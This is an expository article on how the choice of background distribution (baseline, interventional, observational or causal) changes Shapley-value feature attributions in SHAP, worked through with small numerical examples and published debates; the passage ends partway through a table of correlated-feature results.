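# The choice of background distribution in Shapley-based explanations: interventional and observational expectations, and Markov models of the input

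## How an explanation fills in absent features

A predictive model takes a list of input features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and number of open bank accounts, and returns a number, such as the risk of default. A feature attribution divides one such number among the features to show how much each contributed to the prediction. Many attribution methods do this with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a group's joint earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave these methods their usual name, SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations".

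Shapley's rule requires the earnings of every possible subset of a group. A company can still make some profit when only some of its employees come to work, but a model needs every input before it returns anything. To get the prediction "with only income and age known", an explanation method therefore has to fill in the missing values. It usually draws them from a background distribution, and the choice of that distribution changes each feature's share, sometimes a great deal.

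### The Shapley formula

Let $N=\{1,\dots,d\}$ be the set of features. A value function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S\subseteq N$, also called a coalition: it is what the model is worth when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front of it is a probability: if the features arrive in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it in the same spirit, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With two features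 there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

with the labels swapped for $\phi_2$.

In any single order, each contribution is the change in $v$ when one feature is added, so the contributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Their averages over all orders have the same sum. If $v(N)$ is the model's prediction and $v(\emptyset)$ its average output, the Shapley values therefore sum to the prediction minus the average. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts a driver's chance of crashing, where one person's Shapley values sum to the difference between that person's predicted risk and the mean for everyone with a licence.

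This additive property is one of four axioms that people usually cite for the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values.
- Dummy player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

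Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies the efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the short proof. In the simplest kind of game, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some set $T$ and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives everyone outside $T$ nothing, and symmetry with efficiency gives each member of $T$ the share $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in every other game. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of axioms. The main addition is consistency, which requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same.

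The axioms take $v$ as given and don't help anyone choose it, and a machine-learning model allows many choices. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that many value functions are in use, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is harsh, since the theorem still holds for each $v$ separately, but uniqueness doesn't justify choosing one $v$ over another.

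### Three value functions

Some early Shapley-based methods avoided filling in absent features by training a separate model on every subset of the features. With $d$ features this requires $2^d$ models, and the explanation describes all of them together rather than the one model it was meant to explain. Most later methods keep the single model $f$ and adopt a convention for removing features from it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues 26 removal-based methods, whose conventions include setting features to zero, painting pixels grey, blurring part of an image and averaging over random replacements. It also states that the result of a proper convention must equal $f(x)$ when all features are present and must not depend on the original values of any that are absent. Blurring fails the second requirement, because a mountain can still be recognised after it is blurred.

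Three conventions matter for Shapley values. A small example will serve for all of them. Let the model be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=4x_1+2x_1x_2,$$

where both features are 0 or 1, and let the input to explain be $(1,1)$, with prediction 6. The model returns 4 for $(1,0)$ and 0 whenever $x_1=0$. In the data the two features tend to go together: $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each have probability 0.4, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have probability 0.1. The average prediction is $0.4\cdot 6+0.1\cdot 4=2.8$.

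**Baseline.** Pick one fixed reference input $x'$ and copy the absent values from it:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the explained input's values on $S$, and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the coalitions $\emptyset$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ have values 0, 4, 0 and 6. The Shapley values are therefore $\phi_1=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(6-0)=5$ and $\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(6-4)=1$. Feature 1 gets its own term, 4, and the two features split the interaction term, 2, equally.

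With a single baseline, one model run per coalition gives an exact answer, but that answer depends on the baseline. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use an all-zeros baseline to explain the output of a linear model of height, weight and gender for a man. If the data encode male as 0, gender gets a value of 0. If they encode male as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, gender gets −10, even though the person and the prediction are the same. Using the average of each feature as the baseline removes this discrepancy in the linear case, but it compares the man with someone who is half female and half male.

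**Interventional.** Replace the single reference by a random one. Draw a row $X$ from the data, overwrite its values on $S$ with those of the explained input, run the model, and average over many draws:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Each input made this way is a spliced input, which combines feature values from the explained case and a background case. In the example, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction, 2.8. For $\{1\}$, the model gets $x_1=1$ and a random $x_2$, which is 1 with probability 0.5, so $v(\{1\})=4+2\cdot 0.5=5$. For $\{2\}$, it gets $x_2=1$ and a random $x_1$, so $v(\{2\})=0.5\cdot 6=3$. The Shapley values are 2.6 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$.

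Since the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, these are also the averages of the baseline values over all baselines. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives $(5,1)$, as above. The baseline $(1,1)$ gives $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ gives $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(6,0)$. The average weighted by the baselines' probabilities is $0.4\cdot 5+0.1\cdot 6=2.6$ for the first coordinate and $0.4\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 2=0.6$ for the second.

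The term "interventional" comes from the theory of causation, in which an intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of what normally determines it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply the idea to the model's inputs, which they formally distinguish from the real properties those inputs record. Entering a different income into the program is an intervention in their sense. It doesn't change the applicant's actual income, so the calculation requires no knowledge of how a raise would affect the applicant's other features.

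Setting the known features by hand breaks their link to the absent features but preserves the links among the absent features. Suppose age is known while height and weight are absent. The interventional expectation takes height and weight together from one person in the data, so tall people stay heavier on average. It ignores age when it does this, so a forty-year-old may get the height and weight of a toddler. Drawing each absent feature separately could also combine a toddler's height with an adult's weight. Some methods, including Quantitative Input Influence (2016), do draw features separately, but this gives a different value function. In the two-feature example, when both features are absent, separate draws make all four combinations equally likely, so $v(\emptyset)$ falls from 2.8 to 2.5 and the Shapley values become 2.75 and 0.75. With more features, the two conventions can differ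 on any coalition that leaves out at least two of them.

**Observational.** Draw the absent features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The observational expectation is the model's average output over the cases in the population that share the known values. Among cases with $x_1=1$, a fraction $0.4/0.5=0.8$ also have $x_2=1$, so $v(\{1\})=4+2\cdot 0.8=5.6$. Similarly, $v(\{2\})=0.8\cdot 6=4.8$. The Shapley values are 2.0 and 1.2.

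| | Baseline $(0,0)$ | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 4 | 5 | 5.6 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $\phi_1$ | 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| $\phi_2$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The baseline column sums to 6, the prediction minus $f(0,0)=0$. The other two columns both sum to 3.2, the prediction minus the average, but feature 2 gets twice as much in the observational column. Most of that difference comes from the order in which feature 2 is added first, where its marginal contribution is 0.2 under the interventional expectation and 2.0 under the observational one. The 0.2 is the change in average output when $x_2$ is set to 1 in every row of the data: the output changes only in the rows $(1,0)$, a tenth of the total, where it rises by 2. The other 1.8 comes from the correlation between the features rather than from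 how the model uses $x_2$, since cases with $x_2=1$ mostly have $x_1=1$ as well, and $x_1$ drives the output. A feature can receive credit this way even if the model never uses it.

### When the two expectations agree

If the features are independent of one another, knowing some of them carries no information about the rest, so $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_{\bar S})$. For discrete features it follows that

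$$\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,p(X_{\bar S}=z\mid X_S=x_S)=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,p(X_{\bar S}=z)=\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

When the features are independent, every coalition has the same worth under both definitions, so the Shapley values coincide. If all four combinations in the example have probability 0.25, each feature still equals 1 with probability 0.5, and both methods return 2.75 and 0.75. Separate draws gave the same values earlier because they treat the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree only under mutual independence. This is correct as a statement about all models at once, but the functions can agree for particular models without independence. For example, a constant model gets Shapley values of zero under both.

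The two expectations are especially easy to compare in a linear model. If $f(x)=b+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ and $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$, then adding $i to any coalition under the interventional expectation replaces $\mu_i$ with $x_i$ and changes nothing else. The order in which features are added therefore doesn't matter, and $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ however strongly the features depend on each other. The observational values match this formula when the features are independent but generally differ from it when they are not. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated three normally distributed features with mean zero and a linear model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3. For the input $(1,1,1)$ and independent features, both methods gave 1, 2 and 3. When they introduced correlation, the observational values spread the credit among the correlated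 features.

### One paper, both definitions

Much of the confusion over which expectation SHAP uses goes back to the paper that named it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of $\mathbb E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, the observational expectation. To use this definition one needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, for every coalition, and people rarely have it. So Lundberg and Lee simplified in two steps:

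$$\mathbb E[f(z)\mid z_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)]\;\approx\;f\bigl(z_S,\,\mathbb E[z_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" starts with the observational value function. It assumes independent features to replace this with the interventional one, then assumes a linear model to replace that with a baseline of feature averages. It calls both assumptions optional.

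Kernel SHAP, the estimator in the same paper that works for any model, inherited the first step. As Aas and colleagues explain, it has two separable parts. One part obtains the Shapley values by weighted regression. It looks for numbers $\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}k(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

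The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces $\phi_0=v(\emptyset)$ and makes the feature values sum to the full coalition's value minus $v(\emptyset)$. In the example, with the interventional $v$, fitting the coalition $\{1\}$ exactly would require $\phi_1=5-2.8=2.2$, and fitting $\{2\}$ exactly would require $\phi_2=3-2.8=0.2$, but the two values must sum to 3.2. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, the regression splits the missing 0.8 equally, giving $\phi_1=2.6$ and $\phi_2=0.6$. When there are too many coalitions to enumerate, Kernel SHAP samples them, favouring those with large weights.

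This regression would work with any value function. What decides between them is the other part, the estimate of $v(S)$:

$$v(S)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$ are rows of the training data, chosen without regard to $x_S$. Take ten rows in the proportions of the example: four of $(1,1)$, four of $(0,0)$ and one each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. To estimate $v(\{2\})$, set $x_2$ to 1 in all ten. Five rows then read $(1,1)$ and five read $(0,1)$, and the average output is 3, the interventional figure. Although Lundberg and Lee wrote "assume feature independence", the procedure needs less than that even as an approximation to the observational expectation. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that it treats the known features as independent of the absent ones and leaves the dependence among the absent ones intact.

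The documentation of SHAP, the software library for these methods, now describes the replacement as a way to simulate missing values using a background dataset that the user supplies. If the dataset is one row of zeros, a missing feature is set to zero and the result is a baseline Shapley value. If the dataset has many rows, the result is an interventional Shapley value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used packages take the interventional approach, while researchers remain divided.

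Papers also use different names for these expectations, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which values a paper has computed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues use "observational" and "interventional". Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "conditional" and "marginal", partly to avoid confusing an intervention on a model's inputs with one on the world. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee for it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) normally uses "plain SHAP" to mean the observational version, and describes "interventional" SHAP as drawing each absent feature independently from its own distribution.

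Two groups drew opposite lessons from the 2017 approximation within the same year. Aas and colleagues aimed to compute the values as defined. They argued that the independence assumption "may give very wrong explanations" and built estimators that respect the dependence between features. Janzing and colleagues held that the approximation was the right concept and the definition was the mistake, and they cited the work of Aas and colleagues as an example of an improvement that makes matters worse. Neither side disputes what Kernel SHAP computes. In the example, it returns 2.6 for feature 1, which is 0.6 too high if the target is the observational value of 2.0 but correct if the target is the interventional value.

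## A feature the model never reads

The case for the interventional target rests largely on one small example. Janzing and colleagues take a model with two binary inputs that returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The two features are always equal in the data, where $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 1/2. Feature 2 is a dummy feature because changing it never changes the output.

Under the observational expectation, $v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12$ and $v(\{1\})=v(\{1,2\})=x_1$. The coalition $\{2\}$ is also worth $x_1$, because anyone who knows $x_2$ knows $x_1$ too. So

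$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(x_1-x_1\bigr)=\frac{x_1}{2}-\frac14.$$

For the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1/2 above average, and the observational expectation gives each feature 1/4. Under the interventional expectation, overwriting $x_2$ in every row doesn't change $x_1$, so $v(\{2\})$ stays at 1/2. Feature 2 therefore gets 0, and feature 1 gets the full 1/2.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already published a more lopsided case. Their model is $f(x,y)=y^2$, and the data contain three kinds of row:

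| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f=y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When $\epsilon$ is tiny, the average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features for the input $(5,5)$. Either value alone identifies the rare row and raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature comes first therefore receives all 22.5, and each feature averages 11.25 over the two orders, although the model never reads $x$. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead a fairness audit, because an auditor who requires that a feature play no role could see a large value for it and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They saw the same effect in a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features.

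### Why no axiom fails

These results are consistent with the dummy player axiom, which requires a zero attribution for feature $i$ only when $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. Feature 2 does not meet this condition in the first example, where $v(\{2\})=x_1$ and $v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12$. Shapley's theorem concerns only $v$, so the axiom does not apply to feature 2 even though $f$ does not depend on it.

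Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a second Dummy axiom, this time about $f$: a feature that the model doesn't reference must get zero. Baseline and interventional values always satisfy it. If $f$ ignores feature $i$, then copying $x_i$ into an input doesn't change the output, so $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ and the original axiom gives feature $i$ zero.

This is an additional requirement, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues deny that it is useful in general. Many models may fit the same data equally well, and someone who wants to learn about the data may not care which of several correlated features a particular model uses. The model in Janzing's example is $f=x_1$. Another model, $g=x_2$, returns the same number on every case that occurs. Interventional values give all the credit to feature 1 for $f$ and to feature 2 for $g$. Observational values are identical for both models, because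 they depend only on outputs for inputs that have positive probability. Telling $f$ from $g$ requires running them on $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, which are off-distribution. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) discuss a third such model, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which reads both features even though either is redundant once the other is known.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that observational values can break linearity, but linearity holds as long as the list of features stays fixed. In their example, they explain $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ 22.5, and $f_2=x$ with $x$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ nothing. They then explain the sum $y^2+x$ with both features, and $y$ gets $(30-3.5)/2=13.25$ instead of 22.5. If all three explanations include both features, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25. Dropping an unread feature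 from the list leaves the other features' interventional values unchanged, but it can change their observational values. Here, adding $x$ to the list for $y^2$ cuts the observational credit of $y$ from 22.5 to 11.25.

Their complaint about symmetry applies to both expectations. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, with independent features. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability $p$ and feature 2 equals 2 with probability $q$; otherwise each equals 1. For the input $(2,2)$, feature 1 gets $2-(1+p)=1-p$ and feature 2 gets $1-q$. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.5, even though the features play the same role in the model and both equal 2. Janzing and colleagues reply that the Shapley values should differ, because they explain why the output differs from its average, and a feature further from its own mean contributes more to that difference. They add that $v$ isn't symmetric here, since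 $v(\{1\})=2+\mathbb E[X_2]$ and $v(\{2\})=2+\mathbb E[X_1]$.

Janzing and colleagues' reply is convincing, but it fits a little awkwardly with their first example. In that example they insisted that a property of $f$ matters even though the axiom holds for $v$, but here they are satisfied that symmetry holds for $v$. The axioms can't justify treating the two cases differently. Justifying that requires a separate view of what the attributions should measure, and they take theirs from the theory of causation.

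### The causal argument

The argument starts from the difference between a person's actual income, $\tilde X_1$, and the number $X_1$ that someone types into the program. In normal use, $X_j=\tilde X_j$ for every feature.

We next treat the inputs as causes of the output $Y$, which is the number the program returns, not the event it is meant to predict. The typed numbers certainly determine what the program computes, even though it is hard to establish whether income affects default.

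Now apply the do-operator of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this theory. The notation $do(X_T=x_T)$ stands for an intervention that sets the inputs in $T$ to $x_T$. Typing a new number into one field doesn't alter the other fields, so the remaining inputs keep the joint distribution they have in the data. Hence

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb E[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})],$$

which is the interventional expectation. With three discrete inputs and only the first one set, it equals $\sum_{x_2,x_3}f(x_1,x_2,x_3)\,p(x_2,x_3)$. The observational expectation has $p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)$ in place of $p(x_2,x_3)$, and so combines the effect of $x_1$ with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. In the example $f=x_1$, typing 1 for $x_2$ in every case leaves $x_1=0$ in half of them, and the average output is 1/2. Selecting the cases that already have $x_2=1$ gives an average of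 1.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument into an attack on the observational expectation. Take a linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If the expected value of each feature is linear in the other, the observational value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\bigr).$$

When the model ignores feature 1, so that $\beta_1=0$, the feature's attribution is $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2x_1$. In the order that adds feature 1 first, it gets $\rho\beta_2x_1$, the credit it would deserve if changing it also changed feature 2. In the other order, feature 2 gets credit as if changing it also changed feature 1. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and is "fundamentally flawed".

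The conclusion follows only if we interpret a Shapley value as an effect. An observational expectation is a forecast of the output from partial knowledge of the input. Learning $x_2$ can change this forecast even if $x_2$ has no effect on the output, just as a falling barometer can change a forecast of rain without causing rain.

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, which is weaker than their argument. In one experiment, they picked four features at random from a set of smartphone motion data, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and computed both the interventional and observational values. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured each method's error against $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb E[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the model's coefficient. For a linear model, that formula is the interventional value, so the experiment couldn't have favoured the observational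 method. It does show how far apart the two methods can be on real data.

### Body mass index in a mortality model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that it can be useful to give credit to a feature the model never reads. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using data on 25,535 people surveyed between 1999 and 2014 in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The model read age, income relative to the poverty line, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The data also included body mass index (BMI), but they left it out of the model.

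The model doesn't read BMI, so BMI's interventional value is zero for everyone. The observational values were calculated by treating the features as jointly normal, with estimated means and covariances. When only the model's four features were included, the observational values looked much like the interventional ones. When BMI was added, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important. BMI is correlated with features the model does read, most obviously waist circumference, so knowing a person's BMI changes the expected prediction.

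The choice of expectation matters when someone has removed a sensitive feature on purpose. A lender may delete ethnicity from a model's inputs, but the remaining inputs can still predict much of it and so act as a proxy. The interventional value of ethnicity is then zero however the model uses those inputs, while the observational value can reveal the indirect dependence on ethnicity. Chen, Janizek and colleagues add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations directly, can also find proxies.

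But a zero observational value for a protected feature doesn't show that the model's predictions are independent of it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives a counterexample in which $X_1$ is equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 1 or 2, the protected feature is $X_2=X_1^2$, and the model is $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1$. Given $X_2=4$, the output is $\beta_0+2\beta_1$ or $\beta_0-2\beta_1$ with equal probability; given $X_2=1$, it is $\beta_0+\beta_1$ or $\beta_0-\beta_1$. The average is $\beta_0$ in both groups, so the observational value of $X_2$ is zero for everyone, yet the group with $X_2=4$ gets all the extreme predictions. A non-zero value is also ambiguous. If the survey had recorded grey hair, it would get credit in the mortality model only because it is correlated with age, which the model uses.

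An interventional value of zero for one person does not prove that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, someone with exactly average income gets zero for income even if income has the largest coefficient. The dummy player axiom gives zero to a player who contributes nothing to any coalition, but as Raskutti and colleagues point out, a player can also get zero because positive contributions to some coalitions cancel negative contributions to others.

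### Features that act through other features

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Its interventional value for season is zero. But winter makes days colder, and cold days reduce the prediction, so season affects the prediction indirectly. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Shapley Values* that interventional values miss all such indirect effects and so leave out root causes, which people often mention first when they explain something.

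Their value function looks the same as Janzing's:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)].$$

Janzing and colleagues apply the do-operator to the number typed into the program, which leaves the other inputs as they were. Heskes and colleagues don't distinguish that number from the real property it describes. They apply the do-operator to the property itself and let the absent features change in response, so setting the season to winter also lowers the temperature.

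They work this out for $f=\beta x_2$, where both features have mean zero and $\mathbb E[X_2\mid x_1]=\alpha x_1$. Let $X_1$ be the season and $X_2$ the temperature. Setting the season shifts the expected temperature to $\alpha x_1$, so $v(\{1\})=\alpha\beta x_1$. Setting the temperature gives $v(\{2\})=\beta x_2$, and setting the season as well adds nothing. Therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\beta x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1.$$

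Here the causal values equal the observational ones. If feature 2 causes feature 1 instead, the data can have the same distribution, but setting feature 1 no longer changes feature 2, and $\phi_1$ falls to zero. The next table gives the credit for the unread feature under four causal structures that all produce the same data distribution.

| In the world | Interventional $\phi_1$ | Observational $\phi_1$ | Causal $\phi_1$ |
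|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

Only the causal column changes from row to row. The same reasoning applies to Janzing's example, where the model reads $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. If the real feature 2 causes the real feature 1, the causal value of $x_2$ is $x_1/2-1/4$. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a hidden factor causes both, that value is zero.

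Heskes and colleagues then trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with trend, season and weather among its features. They compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. The temperatures were almost equal, 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius, and so were the predicted rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Interventional values explained both days in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and they differed between the days, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. (Asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders that add causes before their effects, put most of the weight on season.)

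To compute causal values, a user has to say which features come before which in the causal order. For features that share a place in that order, the user must also say whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. If all features share one place, the causal values equal the interventional ones when hidden common causes explain all the correlations, and the observational ones when mutual influence does. Someone who wants a causal reading and rejects Janzing's distinction between the numbers typed into a model and the real properties they describe therefore makes a strong assumption about the world with either standard method.

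Causal values aren't better for every purpose. An engineer checking what a program reads has no use for credit that season gets through its effect on the weather. And if the user's causal assumptions are wrong, the explanation will be wrong too, even if the model is simple and fully known. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to rely less on the user's assumptions by estimating the causal graph from the data, but the data don't always determine the graph. For example, all four rows of the table above share one distribution.

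### A feature the model reads for good reason

The reverse of Janzing's case also causes trouble. His $x_2$ is informative and the model doesn't read it. A feature can also be unrelated to the outcome and still be one that a good model must read. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

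where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, $C$ has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes.

Take a patient with a reading of 150 after a breakfast with $C=100$. From the reading alone, the probability of diabetes is 0.922. With the breakfast known as well, it falls to 0.566, because the carbohydrates account for part of the high reading. The breakfast alone leaves the probability at 0.15. The observational Shapley values, for a model that predicts as well as possible, are

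$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.566-0.922)=-0.178,$$

$$\phi_G=\tfrac12(0.922-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.566-0.15)=0.594.$$

A reader could take the negative value to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. In causal theory, glucose is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Two independent causes of a collider become associated once its value is known, and this association is called collider bias. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor because it helps the prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

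Switching to a different value function from the previous sections of the dispute doesn't help. A good model lowers its risk estimate as $C$ rises, so a large breakfast gets a negative interventional value as well. Martin and Haufe computed the causal values of Heskes and colleagues for this example and found the same pattern. Their own remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, replaces the marginal contribution of feature $j$ with

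$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(S)],$$

and averages it with the usual Shapley weights. The method observes the feature of interest and sets the others, the context, by intervention. Here $Y$ is the real outcome rather than the model's output.

For breakfast in the context of glucose, setting $G$ by hand cuts its links to diabetes and breakfast. Breakfast then carries no information about diabetes, so its value is 0. For glucose in the context of breakfast, setting $C$ has the same effect as observing it, since nothing else in the example causes $C$. Glucose's value therefore stays at 0.594. But the two values no longer sum to $0.566-0.15=0.416$. Martin and Haufe give up efficiency, the property that makes Shapley values a division of the prediction, to remove the spurious association.

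Looking at each feature alone also avoids collider bias, but it misses features that matter only in combination. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, two fair coins are coded 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them shows 1. Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe illustrate the point with the product of the two coins, which doesn't quite work because seeing a 1 on the first coin raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

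In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from glucose, long-term average blood sugar and BMI. High BMI raises the risk by construction, but its observational Shapley values make it look protective because both blood measurements are colliders. The cc-Shapley values have the expected sign. The negative sign correctly describes how a good model responds to BMI once it has the blood measurements, but it would mislead a doctor who read it as advice about weight.

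The method also requires the causal graph. Martin and Haufe had one for their simulations and for a well-studied set of protein measurements, but most users would have to get it from experts. Users would also have to fit two models for every feature in every context, and the number of contexts doubles with each feature added.

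## Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

A rejected loan applicant and a cancer biologist may both want a model's features ranked by importance, but for different reasons. The applicant cares about the bank's specific model, because it made the decision. The biologist fits a model to learn which genes affect a disease, and would accept any other model that predicts as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the applicant needs interventional values ("true to the model") and the biologist needs observational values ("true to the data"). They ran one experiment for each case, both with linear models.

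### Two formulas for a linear model

For a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, as before. The observational value also depends on what the known features reveal about the absent ones. If the inputs follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the absent features have the conditional mean

$$\mathbb E[X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S).$$

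Here $\Sigma_{SS}$ contains the covariances among the known features, and $\Sigma_{\bar SS}$ contains those between the absent and known features. Because $f$ is linear, $v(S)$ is the output of $f$ when these conditional means replace the absent features.

Return to the simulated model $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, and let $x_1$ be independent of both, so that it always contributes 1. Learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, and vice versa. Leaving $x_1$ aside, we get $v(\{2\})=2+3\rho$, $v(\{3\})=3+2\rho$ and $v(\{2,3\})=5$. Hence

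$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(2+3\rho)+\tfrac12\bigl(5-(3+2\rho)\bigr)=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

The interventional values are $(1,2,3)$ throughout, but the observational ones change with the correlations:

| Correlation | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
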